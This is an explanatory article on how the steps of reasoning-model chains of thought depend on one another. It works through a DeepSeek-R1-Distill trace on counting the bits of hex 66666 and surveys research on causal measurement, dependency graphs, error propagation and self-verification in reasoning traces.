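# How the steps of a long chain of thought depend on one another

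## What does it mean for one step of a reasoning trace to depend on another?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, often thousands of words, before it gives an answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples. This working is called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. On a mathematics problem, it looks much like scratch paper, with a restatement of the question, a first idea, some arithmetic, a "wait", another attempt, and a check. Researchers usually divide a trace into steps, most often one sentence each, and study how the steps depend on one another. For example, a sum near the end may use a number from the middle, and a correction depends on the earlier step that contains the mistake. The pattern of these dependencies determines whether one can understand each part of a long trace on its own or only in the context of the whole.

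### How a trace comes about

A language model produces text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. It uses the prompt and everything it has written so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling procedure picks one and appends it to the text. *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a sequence of states and actions, where the state is the prompt plus all earlier tokens and the action is the next token. Each action makes the state one token longer, so the last token of a 10,000-token trace can depend on the prompt and all 9,999 earlier tokens.

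The model uses this context through attention. For each new token, each attention head gives every earlier token a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. A model has many heads (1,920 in the model used for the example below), and each can weight the earlier tokens differently.

In the usual set-up for reinforcement learning, which Aghajohari and colleagues also describe, the model writes a complete trace with an answer, an automatic checker tests the answer, and the whole attempt earns a reward. Training then makes the tokens of well-rewarded attempts more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The reward doesn't score individual steps or require step 40 to use step 12. A trace can contain detours, repetitions and calculations that lead nowhere and still earn the full reward, so we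 can't tell from the training method alone how tightly the steps will connect.

The architecture also doesn't show which earlier steps a given step depends on. Every later token has access to all the earlier text but doesn't necessarily use all of it. An attention head can give a sentence a weight of nearly zero, and a sentence can receive plenty of attention without changing the next word. Finding out which sentences a step uses therefore requires measurement.

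### A short trace with a wrong turn

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) includes a trace short enough to follow sentence by sentence. The problem asks how many binary digits (bits) the hexadecimal (base-16) number 66666 has when written in base 2. The right answer is 19. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four bits, which suggests 5 × 4 = 20, but the leading 6 is 0110 in binary and the zero in front does not count, as Bogdan and Macar also explain in a post of the same name based on the paper.

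The model is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a mid-sized model that learned to reason by imitating the traces of the larger DeepSeek-R1. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that it solves between a quarter and three quarters of the time, so that the outcome depends on how the reasoning goes. Their transcript has 74 sentences, numbered 0 to 73.

The model starts with the shortcut, which gives it 20 bits by sentence 8, and repeats this as a conclusion in sentence 11. In sentence 12 it proposes checking the answer, perhaps by looking for a leading zero. In sentence 13 it switches to another method, which is to convert the number to decimal and see how many bits the decimal value needs. In Bogdan and colleagues' measurements, no other sentence in the trace has a larger effect on the final answer. The model sets up the sum of powers of 16 in sentences 15 to 19 and calculates it as 419,430 in sentences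 20 to 33. This lies between 2¹⁸ = 262,144 and 2¹⁹ = 524,288, so the model arrives at 19 bits in sentence 41.

The trace now contains two conflicting answers. Sentences 42 to 45 state the conflict, and the model then checks its arithmetic. It redoes the conversion from the beginning (sentences 46 to 58), gets 419,430 again, rechecks the powers of 2, and gets 19 again. Only then does it return to the old answer and try to explain the difference. Sentence 66 gives the reason, which is that leading zeros do not count. But sentence 68 brings back 5 × 4 = 20, sentence 71 raises the question of which answer is correct, and sentence 72 repeats the explanation about leading zeros. From sentence 74 onwards, every continuation that Bogdan and colleagues sampled ended in the right answer.

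### Textual, causal and internal dependency

The claim that sentence 42 depends on sentence 11 could be about the words on the page, what would have happened if sentence 11 had been different, or the computation inside the network.

A later step depends textually on an earlier one when it uses the earlier step as a premise, which a reader can tell from the text. Sentence 42 recalls the 20 bits, for example, so it depends on the sentences that introduced them. Bogdan and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o, read each trace and list, for every sentence, the earlier ones whose result or idea it clearly uses. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses more detailed graphs of the same general kind, with separate arrows for a premise that leads to a result, a plan that leads to its execution, and a claim that leads to a doubt about it. In both cases, the evidence is the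 text and a reader's judgement of it.

A later step depends causally on an earlier one if changing the earlier one would change the later one or how likely it is to appear. Because the model samples its words, a single rerun proves little. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) describes the trace up to a given sentence as defining a probability distribution over everything that could follow. A natural test is to generate many continuations with the sentence in place and many with a different sentence there, then compare the two sets. Researchers call each complete continuation a rollout, and the procedure resampling.

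A later step has an internal dependency on an earlier one when the network draws on the earlier step to compute it. Attention weights give a first indication of this. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the weights do not measure causation. They therefore also block attention to a chosen sentence and record how the later predictions change.

In practice, a step can depend on another in one of these senses but not in another. Sentence 22 of the bits trace works out that 16⁴ is 65,536, and sentence 50 multiplies 6 by 65,536 without working it out again. A careful reader would draw an arrow from 22 to 50. But 65,536 is a well-known number, and a model that has memorised it might write the same sentence 50 even if sentence 22 were removed. *Thought Branches* (Macar et al., 2025) describes a related difficulty with removing sentences. Reasoning models often write a deleted idea again a little later,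 so removing a sentence once does not remove its content from the trace.

Just as commonly, a step can influence a later one without being a premise for it. In another trace from Bogdan and colleagues, the model counts how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs for the page numbers of a 488-page book. It gets 89 and then writes, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." That remark raised the probability of the next sentence, in which the model decides to go through every step again, by 0.32. No calculation uses the remark, which supplies no number or rule.

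Lee and colleagues tested whether internal dependency matches dependency in the text. They used scores from the attention-blocking method to predict the arrows in their own graphs of the model QwQ-32B's reasoning on competition mathematics problems. The scores did better than chance, but not significantly better than simply linking each step to its nearest neighbours. Either the blocking method gives a noisy measure of what the network uses, or the network uses something other than what a reader would call the premises. The comparison doesn't show which, but it does mean that a finding about one kind of dependency can't be assumed to hold for another.

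### Direct and total effects

Causal influence can be further divided into total and direct effects. The total effect of one sentence on another is its influence through every route, including the sentences it brought about in between. The direct effect is the part that does not pass through those sentences. For example, sentence 13, the decision to convert to decimal, leads to the value 419,430 at sentence 33, which leads to the 19 bits at sentence 41. If we replace sentence 13 with a different idea, sentence 41 may never appear, so the total effect may be large. If we instead keep sentences 14 to 40 fixed and hide only sentence 13, the model can probably still finish the calculation, because the number and the formula are still in the text. The direct effect would then be small.

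Resampling measures total effects, because the model regenerates everything after the changed sentence. Attention suppression, the blocking method, keeps the written text fixed and stops all later tokens from attending to one sentence. Bogdan and colleagues use it to isolate direct effects, though the effects it measures are not strictly direct. The block also applies to the sentences in between, so the network's internal state at those sentences changes even though their words don't, and some of that change can reach the later step.

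The difference between total and direct effects matters when judging whether a trace has separable parts. In a row of dominoes, the first has a large total effect on the last but no direct effect on it. Likewise, in a trace made of fully self-contained parts, an early decision could settle the final answer even though each part depended only on the result of the part before it. Large direct effects over long distances are therefore evidence against separable parts, but large total effects are not.

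### Measuring a shift in probabilities

Both methods have to express how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, for it. For distributions P and Q over possible answers a, the definition is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) · ln( P(a) / Q(a) ),

where the sum runs over all the answers. It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise.

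Take a case with only two answers, 19 and 20, and invented figures. Without a certain sentence, half of the rollouts end in 19 and half in 20. With the sentence, 80% end in 19 and 20% in 20. Bogdan and colleagues put the distribution without the sentence first, which gives

0.5 · ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ −0.235 + 0.458 ≈ 0.22.

If the sentence had raised the share of 19s to 99%, the result would be about 1.61. The measure therefore rises steeply as a previously common answer becomes rare.

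KL divergence is not symmetric. With the distributions in the opposite order, the 80% case gives 0.19 instead of 0.22. It also doesn't distinguish shifts toward right answers from shifts toward wrong ones. A sentence that moved the rollouts from an even split to 80% wrong answers would also score 0.22, so a high value means that a sentence is influential but not necessarily helpful. In resampling, the distributions usually range over final answers. In attention suppression, they range over the next token, and the score for a later sentence is the average of the logarithm of the divergence over its tokens.

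### Two pictures of a long trace

One view is that a trace is a sequence of modules. A module is a run of consecutive steps that needs only the problem and a few carried results from outside itself. A carried result is something established in one part of the trace and used in a later part. If this view is right, most links between steps should stay inside modules, the trace should have points that very few links cross, and a short note of the carried results should be able to replace all the text before such a point.

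The rival view is that later steps draw on material from all over the trace, such as a remark from the opening, a half-finished attempt from the middle, or a number from an abandoned branch. If so, a cut at any point should cross many links from many different sources, and no short note should be able to replace the missing text.

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) offers a way to tell these apart. It describes a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. The walls between rooms are good but imperfect insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, the temperature varies from cubicle to cubicle. After a few hours it is even within each room but still differs between rooms, and after several days it is nearly the same throughout the building. Each room behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, while in the long run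 the others affect it only in aggregate, and one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole process. Simon writes the rates of heat flow between cubicles as a matrix. When the cubicles are grouped by room, the large entries fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and every entry outside the blocks is zero or smaller than some small number ε. He calls such a system nearly decomposable.

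In a trace, sentences correspond to the cubicles, modules to the rooms, and links to the heat flow. A carried result corresponds to the thermometer reading, as when 419,430 stands for the fourteen sentences that computed it. Sentences can influence only later sentences, so half of the matrix stays empty. We can test a proposed boundary by comparing the number of links that cross it with the number inside the parts on either side. Counting the distinct earlier results from which the crossing links start also helps, because a number that ten later sentences use is still only one result to carry.

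Simon's own qualifications apply well to traces. He treats an economy as nearly decomposable except for consumption, which has strong links to most other sectors. The problem statement has the same role in a trace, since any part may use it, so the definition of a module makes an exception for it. If a trace needed many such exceptions, the modular description would be doubtful. Simon also observes that nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong interactions over great distances, so a long link is not in itself evidence against modules, though many of them would be. Finally, he describes a linear polymer, a chain of identical units, as a very flat hierarchy. A trace in which every sentence used only the sentence before it would have the same structure. One link would cross every possible cut, so no cut would be more natural than any other.

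The measure itself is also open to objection. *Simon on complexity* (2013) points out that Simon's 1962 account leaves out non-linear causation, where small differences at the start can lead to large differences in outcome, and that this casts doubt on how far one can separate the influence of connected subsystems. The objection has some force for traces, since one wrong digit in a carried number can spoil everything after it. A low count of crossing links shows that the later part needs little from the earlier part, but that little may still be important.

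### Cutting the trace after sentence 33

We can try this on the bits trace, just after the model has found the decimal value. The following inventory is an illustration based on reading the transcript, not a measurement. Suppose we delete sentences 0 to 33 and the rest of the trace has to continue as it did.

| What to carry over | Where it first appears | Where it comes back |
|---|---|---|
| The problem: 66666 in base 16, number of bits in base 2 | 0 | 48–54, 67, 73 |
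| The decimal value, 419,430 | 32, 33 | 34–41, and as a comparison at 59 |
| The first answer, 20 bits, and its reason (five digits, four bits each) | 8, 11 | 42, 64, 68 |
| The purpose: count the bits of the decimal value, as a check on the first answer | 13, 14 | 34, 42 |

Apart from the problem, the list has three items, which fit into two lines. The long recheck in sentences 46 to 58 repeats the earlier calculation almost line by line, but it starts again from the digits in the problem, so it adds nothing certain to the list. In principle, a fresh solver could take over from these notes. This is the idea behind factored cognition, which divides a problem among solvers who each see only part of it.

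The list gets longer if the cut is made six sentences earlier, just after sentence 27. By then the model has computed five products (393,216, 24,576, 1,536, 96 and 6) but has not yet added them up. All five must be carried forward, together with the first answer and the purpose, which makes seven items instead of three. As the modular picture predicts, a cut in the middle of a calculation requires carrying more items forward than a cut at the end.

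Two entries are debatable. Sentence 12 had already raised the possibility of a leading zero, which resolves the conflict at sentence 66, so it arguably belongs on the list. But the model might have produced the idea again without sentence 12. The power 65,536 from sentence 22 is debatable for the same reason. We can't settle either case by reading the trace, because both depend on what the model would have written without the earlier sentence.

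A more serious difficulty is that the list was made with hindsight. By sentence 33 the 20-bit answer has gone unused for more than twenty sentences, and the conversion to decimal doesn't require it, so a summariser working at that point might well drop it. The model would then probably reach 19 bits at sentence 41 and stop there, with no conflict to recheck or explain. The trace would be shorter and the answer still right. But if the conversion had gone wrong and produced, say, 22 bits, the old answer would have exposed the error, since five hexadecimal digits can never need more than 20. Whether the later steps *need* the first answer therefore depends on what must be preserved when it is dropped: the final answer to this problem, the course the reasoning took, or the model's chance of catching a mistake it happened not to make.

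## Which earlier steps does each step use?

The inventory for the bits trace came from reading 74 sentences and noting where each item reappeared. Several research groups use a language model to do the same for hundreds or thousands of traces, and store the result as a graph. Each step is a node, and a link runs from it to every later step that uses it, recording only textual dependency.

### The labels in ReasoningFlow

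ReasoningFlow, by Lee and colleagues, is the most detailed of these schemes. Each node is usually one sentence, but a sentence that does two jobs, such as stating a result and announcing a check, is split into two nodes. Each node gets one of eight labels. A Reasoning step derives something new from earlier steps, a Planning step announces what comes next, and a Reflection step evaluates what came before. The other labels are Fact (knowledge from outside the problem and the trace), Restatement, Assumption, Example and Conclusion (a provisional or final answer). The problem has its own label, Context, so that steps can link back to it.

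Links come in fourteen types. Five show where a step's content comes from: *infer* runs from a premise to a result, *execute* from a plan to the step that carries it out, *restate* from a statement to its repetition, *elaborate-fact* from a general fact to a detail, and *exemplify* from a concept to an example. Four lead into plans: *proceed* runs from whatever motivates the plan, *verify* from a claim to the decision to check it, *decompose* from a plan to a part of it, and *backtrack* from a plan to an alternative. Three run from a step to a reflection on it: *positive*, *negative* and *uncertain*. The last two connect claims, *support* when they agree and *attack* when they conflict.

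The annotator looks for a set of premises among the earlier steps that is enough to judge whether the new step is correct, but would not be enough if any premise were removed.

The scheme gives roughly the following for six sentences of the bits trace. This illustration is based on the annotation guide and is not an annotation by Lee and colleagues.

| Sentence | What it does | Label | Incoming links |
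|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Gives 20 bits as the answer | Conclusion | 8 (infer) |
| 12 | Proposes a check | Planning | 11 (verify) |
| 13 | Proposes converting to decimal | Planning | 12 (backtrack) |
| 41 | Arrives at 19 bits | Conclusion | the comparison with powers of 2 just before it (infer), 11 (attack) |
| 42 | Recalls the 20 bits | Restatement | 8 (restate) |
| 50 | Multiplies 6 by 65,536 | Reasoning | the problem and 22 (infer) |

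Sentences 11 to 13 use only nearby sentences, while 41, 42 and 50 each link to a sentence about thirty sentences earlier. Two of those long links follow from rules in the guide. A conclusion has to link to all earlier conclusions on the same question, so 41 links to 11 whatever the model was attending to. A restatement has to link to the earliest version of its content, so 42 links to 8 even though 11 is closer and contains the same answer.

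A similar rule applies to premises. When a model restates a number and then uses it, the graph links that use to the step where the number first appeared, not to the restatement. A trace that restated its earlier results every fifty steps could therefore have many long links, even if each step needed only recent text.

### How accurate the links are

Four of the paper's authors annotated 31 traces by hand, with two people on each trace. The traces contain about 2,100 steps of QwQ-32B-Preview's work on mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. The annotators' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.89 for the node labels and 0.92 for the links. These values are high, though agreement was easier to reach because the annotators had written the scheme themselves and started from the same division into steps.

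The larger dataset has 1,260 traces with 247,700 steps. The traces come from five models that each worked through 30 problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and 24 debating topics. Three are reasoning models (QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss-120B) and two are not (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3). Google's Gemini models annotated the traces one step at a time, identifying each step's incoming links. A language model in this role is often called a judge.

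The automatic links are much less certain than the manual ones. Against the hand-annotated traces, the best judge had an F1 score of 0.646. F1 combines the share of the judge's links that are correct with the share of the correct links that it finds, and a perfect score is 1. A link must also have the right type to count as correct, so some of the shortfall comes from links that join the right steps but have the wrong type. In a second test, a person corrected the judge's output for 30 traces, and the original output scored 0.869 against the corrected version. This test is more lenient, because someone correcting a plausible graph will probably keep some links that they would not have drawn from scratch. Lee and colleagues also expect that fresh annotation would give lower scores.

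The dataset's annotations are also somewhat uneven. The stronger judge's service failed repeatedly on 289 traces, nearly a quarter of the total, so a weaker model with a link score of 0.583 annotated those.

### Few premises, but how far back?

Whatever the model and dataset, a step has between 1.3 and 2.0 incoming links on average, even though QwQ-32B writes about 456 steps per AIME problem and Qwen2.5-32B writes about 29 per debating topic. A trace of 456 steps contains 103,740 pairs of steps, so even at two links per step, fewer than 1% of the pairs are linked. A reader therefore needs very little of the earlier text to check any one step.

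This rules out a trace in which every step draws on dozens of others. It doesn't show that the trace splits into parts, because a step with only two premises may have to fetch them from far away. The effect of distance is easy to work out. A link from step 20 to step 50 passes over thirty of the gaps between neighbouring steps, so adding up the lengths of all the links gives the total number of crossings. With N steps, d incoming links per step and an average link length of L, the total is about N × d × L. Dividing by the N − 1 gaps gives

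average number of links across a cut ≈ d × L.

Lee and colleagues report d. The answer depends just as much on L.

Traces with the same number of links per step can differ greatly in how easy they are to cut. For example, two traces might each have 456 steps and two incoming links per step. In the first, every step uses the two steps just before it, so L is 1.5 and three links cross a typical cut, which makes the trace easy to cut. In the second, every step uses the one before it and one earlier step picked at random, so about 160 links cross a cut in the middle. These links start from roughly half of the 228 steps before the cut. A note of the carried results would need more than a hundred entries, which makes the second trace impractical to cut.

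Lee and colleagues don't publish a distribution of link lengths, but one could compute it from the annotations they have released. They report that about 42.6% of the links would have to be removed for no two to cross when drawn as arcs above the text. Arcs cross when threads of reasoning interleave, as when step 1 feeds step 3 and step 2 feeds step 4. The figure therefore suggests a lot of interleaving, but we can infer little from it about distance, because links can cross even when they are short, like the two-step links in this example.

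The annotation guide describes *execute* and *elaborate-fact* links as mostly spanning one or two steps, whereas *backtrack*, *support* and *attack* links can connect different stages of the reasoning. That pattern would fit a trace made of modules, with answers compared across them. But it is weak evidence, because the judge's instructions included much the same description. They state that sources mostly lie close to the step, and that the usual exceptions are restatements and agreement or conflict between claims. Bogdan and colleagues instead reminded their judge twice to include long-range dependencies.

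Judges can make mistakes about links between distant steps. *CaT-BENCH* (2024) tested how well language models understand the steps of a plan. Models of that time tended to see a dependency between any two steps three or more apart, and they recognised only about a fifth of the pairs that had none. Current judges may do better, but even a few mistakes matter here. Adding 18 false links of 150 steps each to the first imaginary trace, about 2% of its total links, raises the average number of links across a cut from three to nine. With an F1 of 0.646, errors on that scale are quite possible, so even a published length distribution would need checking by hand.

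### Where the errors go

The links also make it possible to follow a mistake through a trace. For the AIME and GPQA traces, a judge model marked the erroneous steps, and Lee and colleagues looked for a path of links from each one to the final answer. In the three reasoning models' traces, 79.6% of the erroneous steps have no path to the final answer, 6.0% have a path to a correct answer, and 14.4% have a path to a wrong one.

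These are unweighted averages over three models and two datasets, so GPT-oss's 61 errors on AIME count as much as QwQ's 3,398 on GPQA. Pooling all 8,134 errors gives 82.8%, 6.0% and 11.2%. The share of unused errors ranges from 64% to 89% across the six combinations of model and dataset. For Qwen2.5-32B, which isn't a reasoning model, the share is only 34% on AIME and 39% on GPQA. For DeepSeek-V3, the other non-reasoning model, it is 90% on AIME and 29% on GPQA, so the share isn't consistently lower for non-reasoning models.

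Missing links could have inflated the main figure, since an error looks unused whenever the judge overlooks the step that uses it. The authors inspected 30 of the unused errors and found that the judge had overlooked such a step in only 10%. In 40%, the model had moved on to another approach, in a third it had corrected the error, and in another 10% it had rejected the assumption behind it. The error labels are less reliable. When the authors reviewed 153 steps that the judge had marked as wrong, they fully agreed with the judge on 61% and partly agreed on another 19%.

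When GPT-5.1 annotated DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces again, the share of errors that went unused hardly changed, at 89.7% instead of 89.3%. The share behind wrong answers fell from 7.0% to 1.1%, and the share behind correct answers rose from 3.7% to 9.2%. The finding that most errors go unused therefore seems fairly solid, but how the rest divide between wrong and correct answers depends on which model annotates the traces.

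A note of the results carried forward could therefore leave out most of the mistakes without losing any premise of the answer. It is less clear whether the model would continue in the same way without them. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) examines ten reasoning models and measures the share of each trace's steps that belong to failed branches. It reports causal evidence that long failed branches bias later exploration and that a model's mistakes still partly influence it after it backtracks.

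### How alike the models are

To compare models, Lee and colleagues break each graph into triplets of a node label, a link type and another node label, such as "Reasoning, *infer*, Reasoning". They measure how much the triplet frequencies differ between models using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence is 0.083 between Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3, but only 0.010 between the corresponding reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

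Which earlier steps each step uses depends more on the task than on the model. Mathematics has more chains of inference, science questions have more conclusions that support earlier conclusions, and the debating topics have long sequences of plans as the model moves from one argument to the next.

This is good evidence that reasoning models' traces have similar local patterns. But triplets don't record distance or position. The two imaginary traces above could have identical triplets, so similar triplets don't show that different models' traces are equally easy to cut.

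### Trees, rounds and loops

Sentence 66 of the bits trace is a useful test for other schemes. It explains why one method gave 20 bits and the other 19, so it needs a link from each method.

*What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) represents a chain of thought as a tree. Its tool, LCoT2Tree, uses a language model to write a numbered outline of the solution. The tool splits the trace at phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" and matches each passage to points in the outline. A passage that moves on to a later point becomes a child of the passage before it, while one that returns to an earlier point starts a new branch higher up. Every passage has exactly one parent, determined by the passage's place in the outline regardless of which earlier passages it uses. Sentence 66 would be placed under one of the two methods and have no link to the other.

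The trees in *ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) come closer to showing dependency, because a link means that the parent is a direct prerequisite. A second layer records the order in which the model visits the nodes and labels each jump as calculation, verification or backtracking. The design works well for the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, because each step needs only one parent. For example, given 3, 11, 11 and 12, dividing 11 by 11 leaves 1, 3 and 12, and the next move needs only those three numbers.

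In most mathematics problems, the dependencies between steps don't form a tree, since a step may combine results from two separate derivations. Automatic extraction of these dependencies has been fairly reliable on two tasks. On the Game of 24, the extracted trees scored 0.94 for similarity to reference trees, though this score compares only their shape. On MATH-500, reviewers accepted about 80% of the extractions at the first attempt.

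*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) divides a trace into a restatement of the problem, a first solution (the "bloom"), a series of reconsiderations ("cycles") and a final decision, but doesn't mark any links between them. The cycles are successive rounds, not loops in a graph. Long rounds are most common straight after the first solution and then recur from time to time. The paper compares them to self-consistency sampling, which is solving a problem several times and comparing the answers.

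If that is right, each round would be close to a module, and the results carried into it would be earlier answers. The division into rounds can't confirm this, because it doesn't record what each round uses from earlier ones. Some rounds clearly do use earlier material. In one example, the second round introduces the idea of fixing a person's seat, and the thirteenth returns to it.

*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds graphs in which sentence 66 can have both of its parents. To keep the judge's input short, however, it lets the judge choose parents only from the current main branch and the end points of a few other branches. The judge therefore usually can't link a later step to a number it uses from the middle of an abandoned branch, and such links are the ones that would count against modules. The paper also merges every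 unbranched run of steps into a single node and has a model summarise it, which in effect treats the run as a module without testing whether it is one.

Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, put no limit on how far apart linked steps can be. They use a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to check every pair of steps and give each link a type and a strength from 0 to 10. But if step 1 supports step 2 and step 2 supports step 3, then steps 1 and 3 may look related as well. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) treats such a link as a shortcut unless step 3 needs step 1 directly. Too many shortcuts would make dependencies look longer than they are.

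Banfi and colleagues then merge steps that repeat each other, which affects about 11% of the nodes and can create loops in the graph. In the bits trace, the first calculation of 419,430 leads to the conflict between the answers, which leads to a recheck that arrives at 419,430 again. Merging the two calculations turns this sequence into a loop. The merged graph makes the return to 419,430 easy to see, but it no longer shows which copy a later step used or how far back that copy was.

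The usual test of these schemes is whether a graph's shape predicts a correct final answer. LCoT2Tree's predictions are on average 5.63 percentage points more accurate than predictions from the length of the trace. On GPQA, Banfi and colleagues report accuracies of 64.8% to 70.5% for their own graphs, depending on the model, compared with 62.9% to 68.2% for LCoT2Tree and 57.6% to 65.9% for length alone. Allowing a step to have several parents therefore gains only about two points. Predictive accuracy is also weak evidence that the links are correct, since a graph could predict failure from its number of detours even if many of its links were wrong. Banfi and colleagues checked only 95 links directly, and an ensemble of judges agreed 85.3% of the time.

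### Tracking the state of the solution

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, leave less to the judge by using puzzles with exact rules (logic-grid puzzles, the Game of 24 and planning problems). A language model translates each step into one of seven operations, such as deriving a result, making an assumption or closing a branch, and puts its content into a fixed notation. Two differently worded sentences that place Bob in house 5 therefore get the same translation. An ordinary program then attaches the step to a tree of the states reached so far and checks whether a derivation is valid and whether a branch can still lead to a solution. The translation is at least 89% accurate on the reference labels for each task.

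In one logic puzzle, the model Qwen3-8B opens two cases at step 66. At step 86 it abandons Case 2, which could still succeed. Steps 87 and 88 derive the result of step 68 again in different words, and step 90 contradicts the assumption of Case 1. Recognising any of these faults requires knowing what happened about twenty steps earlier. On all three tasks, a repeated step typically comes tens of steps after the original.

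ARBOR also found that derivations the current state doesn't permit lie on the path to most wrong answers but few right ones. Traces that contain one have 2.9 times the odds of ending in a wrong answer as traces of the same length on the same task that don't. This is compatible with the finding that most errors aren't on the path to the final answer, since the damage comes from the minority that are. Human reviewers confirmed 78% of the unsupported deductions that ARBOR flagged and 64% of the repetitions, but only 32% of the cases in which it found that the model had given up a promising line too early.

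The state of a puzzle is a short list of carried results, such as the filled cells of a grid or the numbers still available. It contains enough information to decide whether the next move is valid, so a fresh solver could start from it and ignore all the earlier text. That follows from the rules of the puzzles, though, and Li and colleagues exclude mathematical proofs and open-ended reasoning because those have no comparable state. The results also come from one small model. They show that modular solutions to these tasks are possible, but not that Qwen3-8B works from the state alone.

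### Does the judge see links that the model never used?

A judge reading a finished trace can recognise a logical connection even if the model didn't rely on it. The model may not have used the link from sentence 22 to sentence 50, for example. High agreement between annotators doesn't rule this out, because they can agree about what follows from what and still be wrong about what the model used. Using a different judge doesn't help either, because both judges read the same text.

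Lee and colleagues found that their links matched the attention-blocking scores poorly, which supports the objection somewhat, though the scores themselves may be inaccurate. The repetitions in ARBOR also suggest that the objection is right. A judge would readily link a later step to the first derivation of a result, but the model sometimes derives the result again instead of using it. These repetitions are only weak evidence, because some of them may be deliberate checks.

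How much this matters depends on the purpose of the graph. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* evaluates whether the graph's steps are meaningful and its links necessary, and makes no claim about the model's hidden reasoning. That is enough for handing part of a problem to a fresh solver, which needs the logical premises regardless of how the first model came by them. But the graph can misdescribe how the model produced the trace. It may include links to distant earlier steps that the model could do without because it remembers the fact, and it has no link for a failed attempt that supplied no premise but changed what the model tried next.

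## When a model goes back to check or abandon a step, what does it reuse?

Reasoning models often go back over what they have written, either to check a result or to give up on an approach. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), which describes the training of one such model, distinguishes the two in its labelling instructions. Verification means only checking an existing result against a known condition, while backtracking means explicitly abandoning a failed line of reasoning and turning to an alternative. For example, in a problem about gravitational waves, a model has no frequency to work with, so it switches to using the frequency at the moment the two black holes merge.

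Local verification checks a step partway through a solution. In a chemistry trace from Lee and colleagues, the model first calculates the mass of a group of atoms (OCH₂CH₃) as 16 + 13 = 31, then changes it to 16 + 29 = 45 before continuing. Global verification rechecks a whole solution after the model reaches an answer. Sentences 12 and 13 of the bits trace begin a global check of the model's first answer.

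### Why returns are hard on the modular picture

Going back to an earlier step can link steps that are hundreds of sentences apart, so this is where the modular picture is most likely to fail. How much of the earlier text the model needs depends on how it goes back. The table is illustrative and doesn't report measurements.

| Kind of return | What it needs besides the problem |
|---|---|
| Rechecking a sum from two sentences ago | The sum and its inputs, all close by |
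| Solving the whole problem again and comparing | The old answer |
| Rereading the old solution line by line | Every line of that solution |
| Dropping an approach and starting over | At most a note of what failed |
| Taking up an abandoned approach again | The state of that approach when the model left it |

The long recheck in the bits trace, for example, needs the old result only for comparison. Line-by-line rereading is the one case that needs much more than a short note. Going back can also redirect everything that follows, as sentence 13 did under resampling, but that is a total effect and doesn't add to what the model has to carry forward.

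What the model reuses also depends on the task. In the trees that Li and colleagues build from puzzle traces, a typical Game of 24 trace consists of short attempts that all start from the same four numbers, so a new attempt needs only the problem. A logic-grid trace is one long chain of deductions with a few splits into cases. When the model abandons a case, it still needs every cell it filled in before the split, which is more than a new Game of 24 attempt needs but still fits in a small grid.

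### Most checks are local

Lee and colleagues count 19.1 local checks and 6.1 global ones per reasoning-model trace, so about three quarters of the checks concern what the model has just written. The global checks are too few to make a trace hard to cut, because they add at most about six links across any cut if each refers back to a single earlier claim.

When a local check ended in an explicit correction, the judge rated 64% of the original steps and 84% of the replacements as correct. The replacements were also more likely to contribute to a correct final answer (20% versus 5%). Lee and colleagues conclude that local checks steer the reasoning toward the right answer.

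If 64% of the original steps were already right, most of these corrections were unnecessary, unless the judge missed many errors. The model also usually continues from its latest version of a step, whether or not the earlier one was wrong, so later steps would tend to use the replacement anyway. Still, later steps do draw on the replacement more often than on the original, so a note of carried results could usually leave the original out.

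Local checks are also well placed to catch early errors. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) looks for points where a valid segment of a trace is followed by an invalid one, and finds over 85% of them in the first 30% of the trace. A check at the end would have to look back over most of the text to find such an error. However, the early peak is partly due to the definition, because a trace that becomes invalid and stays invalid has only one such point.

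### After the first answer

Global checks mostly end with the same answer they started with. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model marked every line that contained a candidate answer, and human reviewers accepted 94% of a sample of 426 candidates. The paper defines a reflection as the text between one candidate and the next. It calls a reflection confirmatory if the answer stays the same and corrective if a wrong answer becomes right.

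Over 90% of the reflections confirmed an earlier answer, and in most models fewer than 2% corrected one. The text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens but added only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points to accuracy. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

The pattern also appears outside mathematics. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) study three 32-billion-parameter models on mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. Between 84% and 89% of the models' traces propose only one distinct answer, but these traces propose it about five to nine times on average.

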